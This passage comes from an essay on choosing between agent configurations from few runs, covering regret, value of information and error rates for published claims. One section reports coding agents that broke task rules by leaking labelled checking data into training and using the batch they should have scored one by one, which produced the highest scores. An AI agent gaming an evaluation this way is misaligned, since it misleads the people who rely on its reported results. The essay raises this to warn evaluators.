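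Some evaluators only want to know how agents compare on the benchmark's own tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks is enough to tell which of two agents scored higher on the full benchmark. Huang's criteria allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in either direction and up to 25% undecided comparisons. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. Huang makes no claim about future tasks, so even a subset that perfectly matched the full benchmark wouldn't show that the higher-scoring agent would do better on other tasks.

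A fixed target is reasonable when the tested task is the one that matters. Wang accepts it for a driving test with published questions, or for an important open problem in mathematics. A fixed target also avoids the assumption, required by intervals for new tasks, that the tested tasks are a random sample from a larger population. Benchmark builders rarely sample tasks this way. Zhou and colleagues took the newest public problems on a website, but acknowledge that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation.

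Wang thinks most evaluators care about an ability rather than a particular list of questions. D'Oro and colleagues argue that repeating one configuration gives a narrow interval around the wrong quantity. The fact that a sample of tasks is imperfect doesn't justify generalizing from one task, because one task provides no information about how much the tool's effect varies across tasks.

The developer's migration runs every month, and next month's data will contain records that this month's did not. If the agent has to handle the new data from scratch, each month is a separate task. The developer could restore copies of the data from twelve past months and run the agent on each copy once with the planning tool and once without it. The copies take little work to prepare, so this is close to the best use of 24 runs. It would show whether the tool helps on this migration from month to month,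 but not whether it would help with a different job.

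## Choosing an option versus claiming a difference

The developer has to run the next migration either with the planning tool or without it, even though Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.49. Several economists who study medical trials would pick whichever version did better, however small the difference, and ask how much that rule loses on average when chance makes the worse version look better. They consider it a mistake to follow the common habit of keeping the old version until the new one is significantly better.

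### Picking the arm that did better

Regret is the difference between what the best option would achieve and what the chosen option achieves. For a rule that picks one of two options, the average regret is the probability of picking the worse option multiplied by the gap between their true success rates.

Suppose the true success rates are 70% and 40%, and each arm gets three runs. The better arm has more successes 65% of the time, the two arms tie 24% of the time, and the worse arm has more successes 12% of the time. A developer who picks the arm with more successes, and tosses a coin when they tie, picks the better arm about 77% of the time. The average regret is 23% of 30 points, or 7 points, compared with 15 points for choosing at random without any runs. Fisher's two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with three runs per arm, so a developer who waits for significance always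 keeps the old version, and loses the full 30 points if that is the 40% arm.

The table gives the same figures for four runs per arm.

| True success rates | Chance of picking the worse arm | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 48% | 1.0 points |
| 55% and 45% | 39% | 3.9 points |
| 65% and 35% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| 75% and 25% | 7% | 3.5 points |
| 85% and 15% | 1% | 0.8 points |

Wrong picks are common only when the arms are nearly equal, and then they do little harm. *Test & Roll* (2018), which works out the most profitable size for a marketing experiment, relies on the same fact and often arrives at much smaller experiments than a significance test would require. If the planning tool raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, a developer who runs each arm four times and waits for a significant result from Fisher's test will keep the old version about 90% of the time, losing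 45 percentage points of success rate on average. Picking the version that scored better would lose an average of 3.5 points.

Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, used this to choose the size of an experiment. The experimenter states the largest average regret they would accept, then finds the smallest number of runs that keeps average regret below it whatever the true success rates are. With one run per arm and a true gap of Δ, picking the leader selects the worse arm with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so the average regret is Δ(1 − Δ)/2. This peaks at 12.5 points, when the gap is 50 points, so one run per arm is enough for an experimenter who would accept an average regret of 15 points.

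| Largest acceptable average regret | Runs per arm if picking the leader | Runs per arm if adopting only after a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1 | 16 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 |
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 |

By the same calculation, with the developer's four runs per arm, the rule's average regret over many experiments is at most about 6 points. That figure doesn't measure how good this particular choice is, and a developer who accepts a regret of 6 points may still be wrong about which arm is better.

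The guarantee also covers only the kind of work that the runs sampled. Manski and Tetenov show that if a share κ of future cases comes from a group that the trial left out, the worst-case regret can rise by as much as κ. If one job in five is unlike the tested migration, the developer's bound rises from 6 points to about 25, and more runs of the same migration can remove only about 5 of those points.

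Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object that minimising average regret takes too little account of luck. When one arm leads by a single success, one different outcome would erase the lead, yet this rule assigns every future job to the leader. They would instead minimise the average of squared regret, which gives large losses more weight and splits the jobs, with more going to the better-supported arm. For the developer's 3 against 1, with flat priors, 98% of jobs would be run with the tool and 2% without it. The objection seems to matter more for narrower leads than this one.

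### Five hundred and eighty-four runs on one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* gives the best evidence so far on what a few agent runs can be used for. In it, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could run 40 counted experiments to improve the program, using 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006 to check its progress. The final score was the program's AUC on another million flights from 2006 that no agent saw. The starting program scored 0.7148.

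The work had three parts:

- 116 runs compared six agents across several models, usually with three runs per pairing of agent and model.
- 312 runs repeated six pairings (three agents, called pi, OpenCode and Hermes, on two models) 52 times each.
- 156 runs tried the same three agents on GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of those models.

Because of the run-to-run noise described earlier, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of three-run comparisons. Telling two agents apart on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

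These errors were frequent but lowered the score only slightly. In the 312-run part, the widest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, so a team that picked the wrong agent lost at most that much on average. The team could gain more by running either agent three times and keeping the best result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded runs that broke the task's rules and kept the program that scored best on the 100,000 checking flights. The median final score rose from 0.7412 for one attempt to 0.7493 for three, a gain of 0.0081 with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. Ten attempts added only another 0.0055. They specified this policy after scoring the runs, so a fresh test would be stronger evidence, but the interval is well above zero.

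The same three runs can therefore be useless for ranking two agents but still produce a good program. A ranking depends on the difference between two noisy averages, and the noise hides that difference. Picking the best of several attempts benefits from the noise, provided that someone can measure quality accurately afterwards. That was possible here because the checking score and the final score put the runs of a pairing in almost the same order.

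Choosing a program by its score is reliable only if runs that broke the rules are caught first. Ten of the 312 runs broke a rule. Five added the labelled checking flights to their training data, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A team that ranked the runs by score without inspecting them would most likely have deployed a program that broke the rules.

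Switching to the larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, but the smaller model would still have scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each. The gain was 0.0152 with pi, more than twice the gain with Hermes (0.0067) or OpenCode (0.0055). The researchers had not planned to compare gains across agents, and they treat the pattern as something to test again.

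In their figures, three attempts with the smaller model gave a median of 0.7473, almost the same as the 0.7482 from one attempt with the larger model. At list prices, averaged over the agents, the three attempts cost about $1.90 and the single attempt about $9.50.

Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained the delivered programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 rule-abiding programs did worse than the starting program. The benefit of keeping the best of three fell to 0.0022, though its interval still excluded zero. The larger model's advantage fell to 0.0027, and pi's extra benefit from that model was no longer clear. A team choosing from a few runs should therefore confirm its pick on later data before counting on the measured gain.

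Some differences were obvious enough after three runs to act on without a power calculation. On one model, pi cost between $0.05 and $0.11 a run and Claude Code cost between $1.21 and $2.95, mostly because the provider's prompt cache worked for pi but hardly at all for Claude Code.

### What one more run is worth

More information is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. Suppose a run costs $90, the agent will do 20 more migrations, and each failure costs $500 to repair. Raising the success rate by one percentage point then saves $100 on average. Assume for now that the planning tool costs nothing to use.

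With flat priors, the developer's 3 successes against 1 give expected success rates of 67% with the tool and 33% without it. A failure with the tool on the next run would lower the 67% to 57%, and a success without it would raise the 33% to 43%. The tool stays ahead whatever the result, so one more run cannot change this choice.

Even an experiment that revealed both true success rates would be worth only about $140, less than the price of two runs. This is because the tool has only about a 10% chance of being the worse option, and choosing it loses just 1.4 points when averaged over the posterior. With the sceptical prior from the Bayesian section, that value rises to around $220. Ten more runs per arm would cost $1,800 but be worth only $52 with flat priors. To justify that cost, the agent would need to have at least about 700 migrations to do instead of 20.

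The answer changes if the tool has a running cost. Say that extra tokens and maintenance come to $3,000 over the 20 migrations, so the tool has to add at least 30 points to be worth having. The expected gain is 33 points, which only just justifies it. One more run with the tool now matters:

| Outcome of the next run with the tool | Probability | Expected gain from the tool | Net of its cost | Choice |
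|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2/3 | 38.1 points | +8.1 points | Keep the tool |
| Failure | 1/3 | 23.8 points | −6.2 points | Drop the tool |

Without the run, the developer keeps the tool and expects a net gain of 3.3 points. With the run, the developer drops the tool after a failure and avoids a loss, so the expected net gain is two-thirds of 8.1, or 5.4 points. The run costs $90 and is worth the difference of 2.1 points, or about $206.

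This result depends heavily on the prior. Under the sceptical prior, the expected gain is only 14 points, so the developer would drop the tool, and no single run could change that decision. When two plausible priors lead to different choices, as they do here, the developer needs a better prior, perhaps built from earlier ablations.

Health economists use this method to decide how large a trial should be. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* applies it to a proposed trial of alcohol interventions for people with HIV in East Africa. Each extra participant adds to the cost but provides less information than the one before. The trial's net value peaked at $67,000 with 200 participants, assuming policymakers would pay $2,473 for an extra year of life in full health. At $1,014 or $3,042, no trial was worth its cost, probably because the choice was already clear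 enough.

*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* also counts the benefit to the patients inside the trial. A developer can likewise count the value of a successful test run that produces a migration the company can use, which makes the run's net cost lower than its bill.

A smaller experiment can support the same choice as a larger one even when its result is no longer statistically significant. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* examined what would have happened if a completed trial had enrolled fewer participants. The main result became more likely to miss significance, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. This is only one trial, and the treatment both saved money and improved health, so the choice was easier than most.

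### When the default should not be neutral

Picking the leading option treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, so adopting a tool that is 10 points worse counts the same as rejecting one that is 10 points better. Tetenov (2014) points out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that this is roughly a one-sided hypothesis test at the 50% level.

People often have good reasons to favour the old version. A new tool may have unseen failure modes, and removing it later may be hard. But the usual thresholds imply an extreme preference for the old version. Tetenov reports that a 5% test minimises worst-case regret only for someone who weighs losses from wrongly adopting the new option 102 times as heavily as equal losses from wrongly rejecting it. For a 1% test the ratio is 970. Someone who weighs losses from wrong adoption three times as heavily should test at about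 the 34% level, and the developer's one-sided p-value of 0.24 would pass.

Manski (2026) makes the same complaint about medicine in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. Trial designers usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski finds that the theory of testing doesn't justify this imbalance, and that the test doesn't account for how much a patient loses from each error.

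In safety testing the imbalance can point the wrong way. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model four attempts at a simulated network attack, all four fail, and the evaluator must decide whether to add safeguards. Missing a dangerous capability costs M, and adding unnecessary safeguards costs F. If the probability of danger is P, adding them is the cheaper choice whenever P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means whenever

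P > F/(F + M).

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the evaluator should add the safeguards at any probability above 5%.

Suppose a success rate of 20% or more counts as dangerous. With a flat prior, four failures leave a 33% probability that the model's true rate is that high, so the safeguards are clearly worth it. It would take 13 straight failures to bring the probability below 5%. If the evaluator had instead started with a 10% probability that the model succeeds 20% of the time and a 90% probability that it never succeeds, four failures would lower the 10% to just over 4%, and the safeguards would fall just short of being worth it. When the decision is this close, a cautious evaluator would do more runs.

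In the first of these cases, treating the model as safe until a test shows significant danger would lead to the wrong answer. When missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the default should be to assume the danger exists and require evidence against it.

The evaluator should write down M and F, or at least their ratio, before the first run. Anyone who can choose the ratio after seeing the results can use it to justify whatever they wanted to do.

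### Why published claims need a fixed error rate

*Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises a 1955 talk in which the statistician John Tukey separated decisions from conclusions. Making a decision means choosing to "act for the present as if" something were true. A conclusion is a statement that other people will accept and build on until unusually strong evidence overturns it. A high risk of error can be acceptable in a decision. Lakens gives the example of a researcher with plenty of ideas who drops one after a single non-significant study, accepting a 20% chance of having dropped a good one. Tukey thought conclusions needed low error rates, largely because scientists are too numerous and scattered to weigh all the evidence together, so they have to give one another findings they can rely on.

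Suppose the planning tool does nothing and the agent solves the task half the time. The tool will still lead after four runs per arm in 36% of experiments. A developer who ships it by mistake loses only what it costs to run. If the developer publishes the lead as a finding, other teams may spend weeks building their own planning tools. The developer doesn't lose those weeks, so a calculation of the developer's own expected value leaves them out.

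Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) considers a regulator that approves new drugs and companies that profit from approval even when a drug is useless. A company that knows its drug is useless will pay for a trial if the chance of approval by luck, multiplied by the profit, exceeds the trial's cost. The regulator can deter such companies by committing in advance to a false-approval rate no higher than the trial's cost divided by the profit. Tetenov puts the average cost of a final-stage trial at $119 million and the profit at about $802 million, which gives a threshold of 15%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the threshold is 2.7%.

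The same calculation applies to papers about agents. If a published improvement were worth $14,400 to a researcher, and the eight runs behind it cost $720 in total, the threshold would be 5%. If the runs cost $2 each, it would be about 0.1%. By this argument, cheap experiments need stricter thresholds than expensive ones, because researchers can afford to try more bad ideas. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much a paper is worth to a researcher, and most researchers believe in the methods they test. The argument also assumes that researchers pay for every attempt. Someone who can reuse old runs and report only the best comparison pays less per attempt than the calculation assumes.

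*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) extends this reasoning to studies with several comparisons. Under its model, researchers should apply the full Bonferroni correction when the research costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, and no correction when the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Using data on the cost of drug trials, the paper finds that a 5% threshold for one test should become 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three, compared with 2.5% and 1.7% under Bonferroni. In an agent study, each new component needs its own runs, so the model would imply only a mild correction. Splitting one set of runs by type of task adds almost no cost, so the full correction applies.

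Critics of Tukey's distinction between decisions and conclusions reply that real research mixes the two. A company's blog post about its new harness, for example, may report a decision in one sentence and a general claim in the next. Lakens accepts that scientists often have to build on findings that aren't firmly established, so they must decide which ones are worth the risk. *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving* finds the categories clear as descriptions but hard to turn into different methods.

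For agent experiments, the distinction between choosing an option and claiming a difference seems clear enough to use. Whoever bears the consequences of being wrong can choose by expected value, without a significance threshold. People asked to rely on the result need to know how often such claims are false, and a fixed error rate limits how often a useless component will pass. The developer can ship the planning tool today and publish a post with all eight results, the cost of each run and the reason for choosing the tool, but the post should not claim that planning tools improve agents.
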